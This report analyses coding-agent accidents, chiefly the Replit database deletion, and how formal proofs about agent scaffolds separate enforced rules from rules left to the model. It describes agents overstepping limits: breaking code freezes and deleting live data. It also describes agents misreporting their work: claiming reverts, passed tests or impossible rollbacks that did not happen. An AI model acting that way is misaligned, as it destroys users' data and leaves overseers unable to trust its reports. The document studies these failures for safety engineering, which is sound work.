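# AI agent accidents and the false assumptions behind their safeguards

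## How coding agents act, and how their accidents are documented

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work directly on a computer. It opens and edits files, runs commands and keeps going until it has finished the task or has a question for the user, whereas a chatbot answers with text that the user must apply by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and Replit's built-in agent all work this way. Since 2025, coding agents have deleted live databases, users' home directories and code repositories during ordinary tasks, sometimes after the user had forbidden the change and sometimes while the user believed that a safeguard prevented it.

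### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, passes it inputs, controls which of its proposed actions run, and returns the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both call this software a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex.

Suppose a user types "fix the failing test". The scaffold builds a prompt from that request, its own standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a proposed action that the scaffold may execute. The guard, the part of the scaffold that permits, changes or blocks tool calls, checks the call first. If the guard doesn't block it, the scaffold runs the command,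 adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

The model works only from that growing prompt. If a command fails without an error message, or the scaffold passes on only part of the output, the model's next proposal is based on a wrong picture of the machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that leaves a bug in place because it never receives all the error messages. The user's instructions are also just text in this prompt. "Do not touch the database" makes some proposals less likely, but it doesn't affect the code that runs commands unless somebody has also written a matching check into the guard. The instruction may not stay in the prompt either. When a session grows too long for the model's input limit, Claude Code replaces the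 history with a summary, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

The shell, a program that has the operating system carry out typed commands, is the most general of the tools. A command might list the contents of a folder or erase the folder. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working folder and a time limit, so harmless and destructive requests have the same form, and a safeguard can tell them apart only by interpreting the command. In Claude Code, the shell can run any command the user could type. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can access. But Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must provide their own protections.

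### What lies within an agent's reach

Companies usually keep more than one copy of their software and data. The production system is the live one that real users depend on, and a development or staging copy is for testing changes. Losing a production database can mean losing every customer record the company has, while losing a development database may mean losing perhaps an afternoon of work. A command can affect either one depending on configuration that may not appear in the command's text.

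To get into a database or a cloud service, an agent needs a credential, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). The service checks the token and grants all the powers that come with it, even if the task needs only a few of them. Agents come across credentials by reading files. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that, while trying to clear a connection error, read production secrets from a local file and leaked them into an outside service's logs.

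The code is stored in a repository, a folder that holds a project's files and a record of their past versions. Most projects keep that record with a program called git and store a second copy on a host such as GitHub. Git can restore a version that someone saved to the record, but it can't recover work that hasn't been saved there.

A backup is a separate copy used to restore lost data, but product terms can mislead users about what can be restored. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can return to the earlier version. Anthropic states that these "checkpoints" cannot cover databases or deployments. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* uses the same word for a snapshot that includes connected databases, so someone who moves from Replit to Claude Code could easily expect its checkpoints to include them too.

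A permission prompt is the scaffold's request for the user's approval before a tool call runs. In automatic execution, the call runs without one. Claude Code offers several settings between these. A manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands, another mode allows edits and simple file operations without asking, and in "auto" mode a classifier (a model that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so users who keep the default are no longer asked about each command. Users can also turn off the permission checks entirely. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, quotes Anthropic's warning that this can result in data loss or system corruption, and its advice to do it only inside an isolated container without internet access.

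### Which accidents are in question

The accidents discussed here are losses during benign work. Al Hasan and Biswas, who collected failures from the public bug reports of coding tools, call this field operational safety and define it as unintended harm that arises in benign, goal-directed use. In one typical case from their collection, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web deployment and explicitly told it to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had reverted the change.

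A case also counts only if there was an instruction against the loss or a safeguard that the user relied on to prevent it. This excludes another of their cases, in which an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small development dataset. Six months later, the developer received a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been enough. The harm was real, but they mention no instruction or spending limit that the agent overrode.

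Attacks and deliberate misuse are also out of scope. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, which Ezell and colleagues use as a case study, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Such cases need a different analysis because an attacker searches for whatever the guard misses, so a guard that prevents every accident might still fail to stop an attack.

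### Who wrote the record

The company behind the agent usually has the best evidence: the full prompts, the tool calls and the version of the scaffold. But it may not keep that evidence for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers had agreements under which the vendor stored nothing. They add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A vendor's statement is therefore better evidence when the vendor admits a fault or names a specific repair than when it offers reassurance. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive apologised for a deleted customer database. The apology was good evidence that something serious had happened, but it did little to explain how.

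Users know what they asked for and what is missing, but they often don't know which credential the agent used or how a remote service handled the request. The more detailed user reports tend to appear in issue trackers, the public lists of bug reports attached to software projects. Al Hasan and Biswas found that even there, users frequently leave out the exact prompt, for privacy or because it concerns a private project. The researchers therefore recorded only visible signs of autonomy, such as write access and executed commands, and did not try to infer what the prompt had meant. Of the 16,586 issues they gathered, only 547 passed screening as genuine safety failures.

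The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, collect cases across products. Both draw on news articles, and neither systematically holds activity logs. At best, an entry directs readers to the original records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, on files lost to Gemini CLI, uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and lists a single press report, but it links to the bug report and session record that the user, Anuraag Gupta, had posted. The OECD monitor is harder to rely on because a language model writes its summaries. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* reports permanent data loss, yet The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the affected user as saying that a rollback had worked.

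Some press reports get basic facts wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, though AI-written, correctly identifies Anthropic as the maker of the model and Cursor as the product that ran it. The error matters little in a story about a rogue AI, but it gives the wrong company to anyone asking whose scaffold let the command through.

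Multiple reports of an accident can rest on a single witness. The AI Incident Database lists five reports of the Replit deletion, but the accounts in The Register and Fortune (2025) both rely on posts by one customer, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The Gemini CLI case likewise relies on Gupta's account. Several of the best-known accidents are documented this way, and their details are one person's account unless a log or the vendor confirms them.

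### Why a confession does not establish the cause

Headlines like the apology. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, put one at the front of a story about 48,000 deleted files, and Fortune quoted Replit's agent on its "catastrophic failure". A fuller version, in 80 Level

The text that 80 Level reproduces contains the sentence "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". A log can show whether the command was run, but no record of any kind could confirm that panic was the reason. The sentence presents both claims as if they were equally verifiable.

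*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model explains an earlier output, it performs a new computation on the text so far, including that output, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the output. The model could build a plausible explanation from the transcript alone. Reading more transcripts does not help, because an explanation that omits a cause looks the same whether or not the model used that cause. A confession may still be true, but it would probably read much the same if it were false, because the prompt by then contains the deletion, the broken rule and an angry user, and "I panicked" is the sort of thing a person would write next.

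Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard, asking it for an apology letter to Replit's support staff and having it rate its own misconduct on a 100-point scale. The agent also wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

Limited experimental evidence points the same way. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short texts to their authors' ages, then revealed the answers and asked for explanations. One model cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when it saw the texts without context. The study used only three texts on one topic, and guessing ages is very different from running commands.

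In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) began with 395 claims about coding work that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. They declined to classify the error in 56 of these, despite the agents' admissions, because the records did not establish the state of the work. An agent's admission is a reason to check the records and a fair indication of where to look. Of the remaining 339 claims, 25 presented a cause as settled when the evidence had not isolated it. In a separate sample of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

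### What a log adds

The scaffold, not the model, logs tool calls as they happen, so the log can be used to check an agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two across several thousand real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some reports also included claims with no counterpart in the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched through test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported pushing changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

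They also tried using a language model to judge whether the logs supported such claims. On a sample of 99, the model accepted 67%, while a human reader accepted 36%. This gap is a reason for people to read the logs themselves, and another reason to be cautious about machine-written incident summaries.

Logs are also incomplete. They record the command and the text it returned, which may differ from what happened inside a remote database. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record the state of each tool before and after the action, and how the agent gained access to it. Claude Code stores its log as a plain text file on the user's machine, so a user can publish it but could also remove parts of it, and the AI Incident Database is right to call Gupta's file a "purported" record. A log also doesn't show why the model proposed a command, but that matters little for judging a safeguard,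 which would have allowed or blocked the command whatever the reason.

When accounts conflict, this report gives the most weight to executed commands and their recorded output, followed by specific technical admissions from the vendor and the user's direct observations. It gives the least weight to the agent's explanation of its own motives.

### Four questions for each case

What rule did the user expect to hold? In the web deployment case it was that existing code would stay as it was.

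A rule is enforced if the scaffold upholds it whatever the model proposes, and delegated if it holds only as long as the model follows it. The developer's order was delegated, since nothing in the published account suggests that any software checked whether the model obeyed it.

The false assumption in this accident was that the agent would follow an instruction. In other accidents, it was that a test system was separate from the live one, that a credential gave access only to what the task required, that a command did what it appeared to do, that an earlier step had succeeded, or that a human had approved the action's actual effect.

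A mathematical proof can show that a rule holds for every output the model could produce, provided that stated assumptions about tools, environment and people are true. Such a proof could have covered the altered configuration file if the scaffold had contained a guard that refused writes to it and no shell command could reach the file by another route. In the same session, the production system also went down for a second reason, a newly added library that did not work in that environment. A proof of the developer's rule would not have prevented that crash, because the rule allowed additions.

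## What a proof about a scaffold establishes and what it assumes

Nobody can predict what a language model will propose next by inspecting its billions of parameters. A proof about an agent doesn't require that prediction, because the proof is about the scaffold, whose code a person or another program can read.

### Treating the model as a free input

Suppose an agent handles returns for an online shop and must not issue a refund until the customer has confirmed it. The scaffold keeps a variable called *confirmed*, which becomes true only when the customer clicks "Yes". The guard checks that variable before each refund and blocks the refund if the variable is false.

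To prove the rule, a verifier takes the model out and puts in its place an input that can have any value whatsoever. If the input is a refund and *confirmed* is false, the guard blocks it. If *confirmed* is true, the rule allows the refund, and if the input is some other tool call, the rule doesn't apply. That covers everything that could happen in one turn. Since nothing the model proposes can change *confirmed*, the same argument works for the next turn, and so for a conversation of any length. For larger scaffolds, a program called a model checker does this work. (The "model" in its name is the mathematical description of the system under test, not a language model.)

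Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, applies this technique to agents as part of a wider method for checking AI-generated hardware designs, text and code. A language model turns the conversation so far into a proposal, so a whole conversation produces a sequence of proposals, whatever happens inside the model. Because the proof covers every possible sequence, it still holds when the model misreads an error message or the vendor replaces the model.

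### The form of the guarantee

Such a guarantee has the form M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ), where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". M is the scaffold, taken as the set of all histories it could produce, where a history lists the inputs and outputs of every turn. A stands for the assumptions and φ for the rule. The formula means that in every history the scaffold can produce, the rule holds at each turn if the assumptions have held up to and including that turn.

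A proof's guarantee lasts only as long as its assumptions hold. If an assumption first fails in turn five, the proof covers only turns one to four. If an assumption was false from the start, for example because the "test" database was really the live one, the proof never covered any turns.

For the refund rule, A would include at least three statements. The first is that the payment service pays out only when the scaffold sends it a request. This is a statement about tool semantics, meaning the effects a command or service has when it runs, including when it fails. The second is that the "Yes" button is connected to the customer's screen and not to an automatic test script. This statement belongs to the environment model, which describes the files, databases, accounts and connections between them that the guarantee relies on. The third is that no refund can bypass the guard. Computer scientists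 call this condition complete mediation, which means that every action affecting the protected resource passes through the guard.

Another common notation, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, describes one piece of a program at a time. The precondition P is what must be true before the code C runs, and the postcondition Q is what will be true afterwards. For a command that deletes a temporary file, P might be that the path lies inside the temporary folder, and Q that this file is gone and every other file is unchanged. If P is false, Q may not hold. A verifier that has the code can prove Q. It usually doesn't have the code for a remote service, so somebody writes Q from the documentation and adds it to the assumptions in A.

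A careless choice of A can make a proof worthless. If A contained the statement "the model never proposes an unconfirmed refund", the refund rule would follow without any guard. Shashank therefore allows assumptions to restrict only the environment, never the system under examination. But even an assumption about the environment can make a property vacuous, meaning that the property is true only because the situation it covers can no longer arise. In one of the hardware tests, a language model had to formalize the requirements for a queue, and it turned "the producer shall not push while full" into an assumption. That is a legitimate statement about the environment, but it made two of the properties the model wrote vacuous.

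### Enforced, delegated and broken rules

Shashank's formal definitions of the three classes compare what the scaffold guarantees alone with what it guarantees when the model cooperates. For a rule r, written φᵣ, the model contract Ĉᵣ states what the model would have to propose for the rule to hold if the scaffold simply passed each proposal through. With the model's proposal left free, the rule is:

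- enforced if M ⊨ (A ⇒ φᵣ);
- delegated if that fails but M ⊨ (A ∧ Ĉᵣ ⇒ φᵣ) holds, where ∧ means "and";
- broken if both fail.

The refund guard enforces the confirmation rule. If a programmer removes the guard and puts the rule in the prompt, the rule becomes delegated, and it holds only until the model first proposes an unconfirmed refund. If the shop also forbids paying the same refund twice, but the scaffold automatically resends any request that times out, that second rule is broken, because the customer may receive two refunds when the model proposed only one.

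When a proof attempt fails, the model checker usually returns a counterexample, a specific sequence of inputs that leads to the violation. The counterexample is often the most useful result for whoever maintains the scaffold, since it points to the missing guard.

### Ten versions of a returns desk

Shashank tried this on a returns assistant with seven tools, a "Talk to a human" button and eleven rules, nine of them checkable. The rules contained one planted contradiction and five planted ambiguities. He tested ten scaffolds. The first had a guard and was written in 91 lines of Python. The second was a plain loop that ran whatever the model proposed. The other eight were copies of the guarded version, each with a one-line bug.

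A solver found a contradiction between two rules in 0.18 seconds, before any agent had run. The first rule requires an immediate handoff when the customer presses a button. The second requires the assistant to ask whether there is anything else before ending the conversation. If the customer presses the button in the first turn, the assistant cannot obey both.

The guarded version enforced eight of the nine rules. The ninth, about asking whether there is anything else, came out as broken because the scaffold transfers the customer regardless of what the model proposes. This was a deliberate choice between two incompatible rules, so a "broken" result doesn't always mean a programming mistake.

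In the plain loop, all nine rules were delegated, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. Even the two contradictory rules counted as delegated there, because the definition tests each rule separately. A model could obey either of them but not both, so it may be impossible for any model to follow every rule on a list of delegated rules.

Six of the eight planted bugs turned an enforced rule into one delegated to the model. One of them let a customer's confirmation for one order also authorize a refund for a different order. Another stopped the guard from comparing the refund with the amount the customer had confirmed. Neither bug has a visible effect while the model proposes the right order and amount, so tests with a well-behaved model would pass. The formal check took less than a second per scaffold.

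Three Claude models then played the assistant in six scenarios, with 18 runs and 82 turns in total. The guard blocked nothing. All three models ignored a claim in a planted note that a refund was pre-approved and needed no confirmation. The guard made a difference only when a customer failed the identity check twice. The models explained the failure but did not propose the required handoff, so the scaffold forced one. A model can break a rule by omitting a required action, and a guard that can only block actions would not prevent that.

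The guard blocked no proposals in the 18 runs, but this doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Even if the runs were independent samples of normal use, which is a generous assumption for six chosen scenarios, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a forbidden proposal in about 15% of runs. The models also all come from one company. The runs do show that the guard did not interfere with these models, and that most of the difference between a guarded scaffold and an unguarded one is not visible when the model is compliant. The difference appeared when Shashank replayed the solver's nine attack sequences. The plain loop executed all nine, and the guarded version executed only the one against the rule it breaks by design.

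The proof covers a translation of the Python guard into a circuit description. Shashank compared the two on 6,000 random turns but did not prove that they always agree. A returns desk is comparatively easy to guard, because each tool has a narrow purpose and takes arguments such as an order number or an amount. A coding agent's shell accepts whole programs, and no procedure can decide what every program will do. So a guard for the shell has to block some harmless commands or limit what any command can reach.

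### What other verified designs prove

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of rule, one that protects the state of a system. The model must express each action as a record with fixed fields. Ordinary code translates the record into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether it, the current state and the safety rules can all be true together. In the paper's payment example, the daily limit is 500. If earlier transfers total 450 and the agent requests another 100, the new total would have to be both 550 and at most 500, so the transfer doesn't run. Splitting one large payment into small ones fails for the same reason. The paper proves its theorem by induction. The starting state obeys the rules, and every step either leaves the state unchanged or leads to another state that obeys them.

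If the solver finds that the formula can be true, at least one possible outcome obeys the rules. That is enough for a transfer, which has only one outcome as the paper describes it. For a deletion whose extent depends on some setting, the check would have to show that every possible outcome obeys the rules.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) deals with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a network address, and the aim is to prove that it uses no others. One part of the method analyses the scripts without running them, and another blocks undeclared tool calls regardless of the model's output. In the worked example, a skill for summarising web pages declared two capabilities, but the analysis found that it also wrote files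 to a cache.

Metere's definition counts even calls that the scaffold blocked, and no scaffold can stop a model from attempting them. The argument supports only the narrower claim that undeclared calls never execute. This is useful but weak protection against accidents, because a skill that declares irreversible file writes can overwrite the wrong file without using any undeclared capability. Yet once a skill has its proof, Metere's scaffold no longer requires human approval for its declared irreversible actions. That approval was meant to check that the actions would hit the right target, and the proof gives no reason to think they will.

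*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value in the language carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from an untrusted value becomes untrusted too. The paper proves, roughly, that untrusted inputs cannot affect any result that lacks the "untrusted" label, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it.

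The language also has a command, *endorse*, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Using it keeps secrets protected but weakens the protection against untrusted influence at that point in the program. Garby and colleagues let the model decide where to use *endorse* in the code it writes, so part of the rule becomes, in Shashank's terms, delegated. Their agent still resisted attack in all but 2 of the 1,296 runs in which it was attacked on a simulated bank.

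The theorem offers less protection against accidents, because the dangerous instruction often comes from the user. For example, a user's request to tidy up a database is entirely trusted, but the model can misunderstand it and delete the wrong table without any untrusted value being involved.

A fourth design verifies the guard's decision code. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a written security request into a policy function and writes preconditions and postconditions for it. A program verifier then proves the resulting Hoare triple, and the function checks each action before the action runs. The proof establishes that the function meets the conditions the language model wrote.

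### What these proofs take on trust

All four designs depend on complete mediation, which means that the agent has no way around the guard. Wu and colleagues assume this, while Metere relies on someone inspecting the scaffold's source code, or on a separate analysis, to establish it. This condition is hard to meet for a coding agent. The guard may block a deletion in the database tool, but the agent can still write a script that deletes the same table, or use a token it found in a file to send the request directly to the cloud provider.

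The description the guard checks must also match the action. Wu and colleagues call this "structured intent fidelity" and acknowledge that translating open-ended language into formal terms remains unsolved. In VeriGuard, another language model extracts the policy function's arguments from the agent's data at run time, and the proof does not cover this step. If the policy forbids deletions when the environment is "production" but the extracting model mistakenly fills in "staging", the function permits the deletion, as its proved conditions require.

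Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that each action has no side effects beyond those in its description. Garby and colleagues' simulated bank meets such a condition because every tool is a function they wrote themselves, but the documentation for a real cloud service may omit what a deletion does to the backups. Metere also notes that an action that was safe when the guard checked it may no longer be safe when it runs, because the world can change in between.

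Finally, the program people install may differ from the one the theorem describes. Garby and colleagues have come furthest in closing this gap. Their proofs cover the actual program that calls the language model and leave out only the network connection to the model. Metere's theorem requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but the released software searches scripts for known text patterns and could miss an effect written in an unfamiliar way. Conventional verified software has had faults in gaps of this kind, so there is little reason to expect agents to avoid them.

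### Whether the rule captures the harm

Even if every assumption is true, a proof covers only the harms that somebody wrote down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier proves only that no action violates the stated rules, not that every action is safe.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a scaffold that used Lean to check preconditions before each action in a controlled file system. The scaffold blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions and no legitimate deletions, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The logic was sound, but the third that the scaffold missed got through because the preconditions lacked the relevant clauses. The log showed which clauses to add. This was one small test bed with artificial attacks, so the percentages probably won't carry over to other settings.

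Translating a rule from ordinary language into logic causes further errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this translation as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models produced translations with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. They did somewhat better in Shashank's hardware tests, where all 98 formal requirements they wrote were well formed and 44 matched the intended meaning. Accepting them as written would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied.

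Shashank's remedy is to have two language models formalise each requirement separately and to send disagreements to the person who made the request. This caught all 56. The method is weaker when both models make the same mistake. In a programming task about gift cards, both formal versions and the code from all three models contained the same misreading of a phrase, and the method certified three violations until Shashank added another reading.

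Rules about single actions can also miss harm to the task as a whole. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of transaction-handling agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this single study needs replication.

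### A true theorem and a leaked message

An invented example shows how a loss can occur even when a proof is correct. A small company lets an agent send email and gives it a list of three permitted addresses. Two belong to employees, and the third, *project-updates*, is a mailing list. A guard blocks every message with a recipient outside the list. An engineer proves that whatever message the model proposes, the scaffold sends email only to listed addresses. If φ is the rule that email goes only to listed addresses, and A is the assumption that all the agent's email passes through the guard, the theorem is M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ).

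An employee adds an outside contractor to the mailing list *project-updates*. Some months later, a manager asks the agent to tell the team about next year's budget, and the agent sends the full spreadsheet to the list. The guard allows the message because the list's address is permitted. The mail server then forwards a copy to every member, including the contractor.

The theorem is still true. The scaffold sent the message only to a listed address, and the forwarding happened on a mail server that M doesn't describe. But the company wanted the proof to keep confidential material inside the company. Let ψ (psi) be the rule that no outsider receives a message from the agent. The guard alone can't establish ψ, so the proof needs a further assumption, B, that every listed address delivers only to employees. The theorem then becomes M ⊨ (A ∧ B ⇒ ψ). This theorem is also true, but it would not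 have stopped the leak, because B was false. Writing B down might, however, prompt someone to check who is on the mailing list.

### Four diagnoses

The diagnosis of the leak therefore depends on which rule the company had adopted. If it had adopted only φ, the specification omitted the harm, because φ doesn't cover who reads a message after delivery, and the remedy is a better rule. If it had adopted ψ, the guard was sound but relied on a false assumption, so the company needs a way to check the facts.

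Two small changes to the story produce the other diagnoses. Suppose the company had no guard and only told the agent in its prompt to write to permitted addresses, and the agent then wrote to the contractor directly. The rule was then delegated to the agent. An attempted proof would have failed, and its counterexample, a message sent to an outsider, would have been a useful warning. The company would still have had to write the guard, because a proof doesn't block messages by itself.

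Or suppose a guard checked the "To" field but ignored the "Cc" field, and the agent copied in the contractor. Every assumption held and the message still violated the rule, so the guard was faulty. A proof helps most directly in this case, because no valid proof of the rule could exist until somebody corrected the guard.

It is best to classify an accident by the rule that the user or vendor relied on beforehand, because afterward one can always think of a rule that the accident would have violated. If no software checked that rule, it was delegated. If a guard checked it and nothing that ran violated it as stated, the harm was missing from the specification. If something that ran did violate it, the cause was a false assumption or, if the assumptions held, a faulty guard. Telling these two causes apart often requires the scaffold's code or a specific admission from the vendor, so some cases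 will remain uncertain.

One accident can have more than one diagnosis. In the web deployment that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, the order not to change existing code was delegated, and the specification did not cover the crash that the new library caused.

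## The Replit deletion: an unenforced code freeze and a shared database

Replit is a website where people build and publish software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs events and an online community for founders of software businesses. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and had not realised that the database it was working on was also the live one.

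### Nine days in July

On 12 July Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype on Replit in a few hours. Over the following days he worked on a web app for a database of business contacts. He built it entirely on Replit, with Replit's own database and agent, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. By 17 July, The Register reports, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and didn't mind. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, a small automated check of one piece of code.

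At some point he told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned to the project, the records were gone. He announced the loss in a post dated 18 July.

Lemkin therefore didn't watch the deletion happen, and the account of what came in between is drawn from the agent's answers to his questions. The agent said that some database queries had come back empty, that it "panicked", and that it ran a command that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. A message that 80 Level reproduced gives the command as npm run db:push. "npm run" starts a script that the project defines, so you can't tell from the command what the script does or which database it connects to. A script with this name usually changes a database's tables to match a description in the code, and it can drop tables that aren't in the description. If the queries came back empty before the command ran,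 something may already have been wrong with the data or the connection.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverts database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and posted on 19 July that it had worked. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it manually, Fast Company credits Replit, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". Every account agrees that the data was recovered, and Lemkin's post is the closest to the event.

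On 20 July he tried another freeze. The agent broke it seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

### Who vouches for what

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. His admission is the strongest evidence in the case, and it establishes that an agent doing development work could reach live data and deleted some of it. Masad also acknowledged complaints about code freezes in general, but he didn't describe this freeze.

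Lemkin is the source for the freeze, the successful rollback and the eleven warnings in capital letters. It isn't entirely clear what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about them, from a video, directly after a passage on a 4,000-record database of fictional people, so he may have been forbidding fake data. Either way, the agent didn't follow an order he repeated eleven times. The Stack objects that he never published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so the wording and timing of the freeze are unconfirmed.

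The agent is the only source for the empty queries, the panic and the command. The exact record counts also come from the agent, although SaaStr has since repeated them as fact and Lemkin presumably knew roughly how many contacts he had. The agent's messages are poor evidence. In one it was wrong about the rollback, and in another, which Tom's Hardware reproduces, it described the loss of "months of work" in a project that was at most nine days old.

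NDTV reported that Masad promised to refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem. Replit does not appear to have published one. Its blog post from that month, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, presents new features such as separate databases and a better rollback. Without a postmortem or a log, outsiders can't tell which command removed the records.

### A freeze that was only text

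Replit had no software switch for a code freeze, and SaaStr states that enforcing a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture. Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in the prompt, which makes it a delegated rule. His warnings in capitals were delegated rules too, and none of these sentences gave the scaffold anything to check. Fortune described the freeze as a protective measure that the system was in, and the agent called it a "protection freeze", but both phrases wrongly suggest that such a switch existed.

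Trying to prove that the code freeze protected the database would have exposed the flaw immediately. A model that can propose any action can propose deleting the contacts table in the first turn, and the scaffold will run it whether the prompt contains one warning or eleven.

To enforce a freeze, the scaffold would need a variable that only a user's click can set or clear, and a guard that refuses every call that could write anything while the variable is true. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages its user's mail and calendar, has something similar. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a read-only session has no file-editing tools, and the guard denies shell commands. But other companies' agents running inside OpenClaw can keep their own tools, so the restriction may not cover them.

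A guard that blocked every edit to the code would have enforced a "code freeze", but the records would still have disappeared, because a database command can delete data without changing any code. Lemkin's fuller phrase, "code and action freeze", covers the database. It also rules out running tests, since a test may write to the database.

The chat-only mode that Masad announced lets the agent discuss the project but change nothing. SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. It would, provided the mode removes every tool that can write and the model can't leave the mode by itself, but it would also stop all work. Lemkin seems to have wanted the agent to keep running tests without changing his code or data, which requires a second database for the tests.

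### One database under two names

At the time, Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live customers. SaaStr admits this was partly its own mistake: "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database."

Suppose Replit had already installed a guard that blocks every write to a database labelled "production", and suppose someone had proved it correct. Let φ be the rule that every write the scaffold executes goes to a database without that label. Let ψ be the rule Lemkin cared about, that no write by the agent changes live data. With A standing for the usual assumptions, including complete mediation, the proof gives

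M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ).

To reach ψ it needs another assumption, B, that every database holding live data has the label "production":

M ⊨ (A ∧ B ⇒ ψ).

Nothing made B true, because the same database served both development and production. Labels could also be wrong. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Development Database*, a user noticed the heading "Development Database" above a database full of live customer data, with no other database on offer, and asked whether this was "not actually production data". Another user answered that Replit had so far changed only the interface and would migrate existing apps later. A guard relying on that heading would have allowed the agent to delete everything, and φ would have held throughout.

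Correcting the label wouldn't have helped much. If the only database is labeled "production", the guard blocks every write, including the one that creates the table the next feature needs. The agent can then build very little, and the user will probably turn the guard off. When one database has two uses, any label is wrong for one of them, so Replit had to create a second database before a proof about labels could protect anything.

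### A rule that would have sufficed

The rule that would have saved Lemkin's records is that no tool call in an agent session changes data used by the published app. The simplest way to enforce it is to give the session a connection that leads only to a separate development database. The guard then doesn't have to interpret commands or trust labels. The agent could run db:push, drop every table it can reach, and leave the live app untouched. A proof of this rule would assume that:

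- the two databases have separate storage, so a write to one never appears in the other;
- the data worth protecting is in the production database;
- the session cannot obtain another connection that can write to production, for example from a password in a file;
- the database server really refuses writes that a connection's permissions don't allow;
- whatever later carries changes from development to production preserves the live data.

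Engineers can test most of these assumptions. For the first, they can add a marker row to the development database and look for it in the live app.

Separating the development and production databases would not have saved the contacts if the only copy had been in the development database. The Stack thought "production" a rather grand word for what it saw as a pet project. But Masad said the agent deleted production data, which suggests that the live app did use the contacts, so separation would probably have protected them. It would not have enforced the freeze, and the agent would still have disobeyed, but Lemkin would have lost only test data.

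### The repair and the remaining routes to data loss

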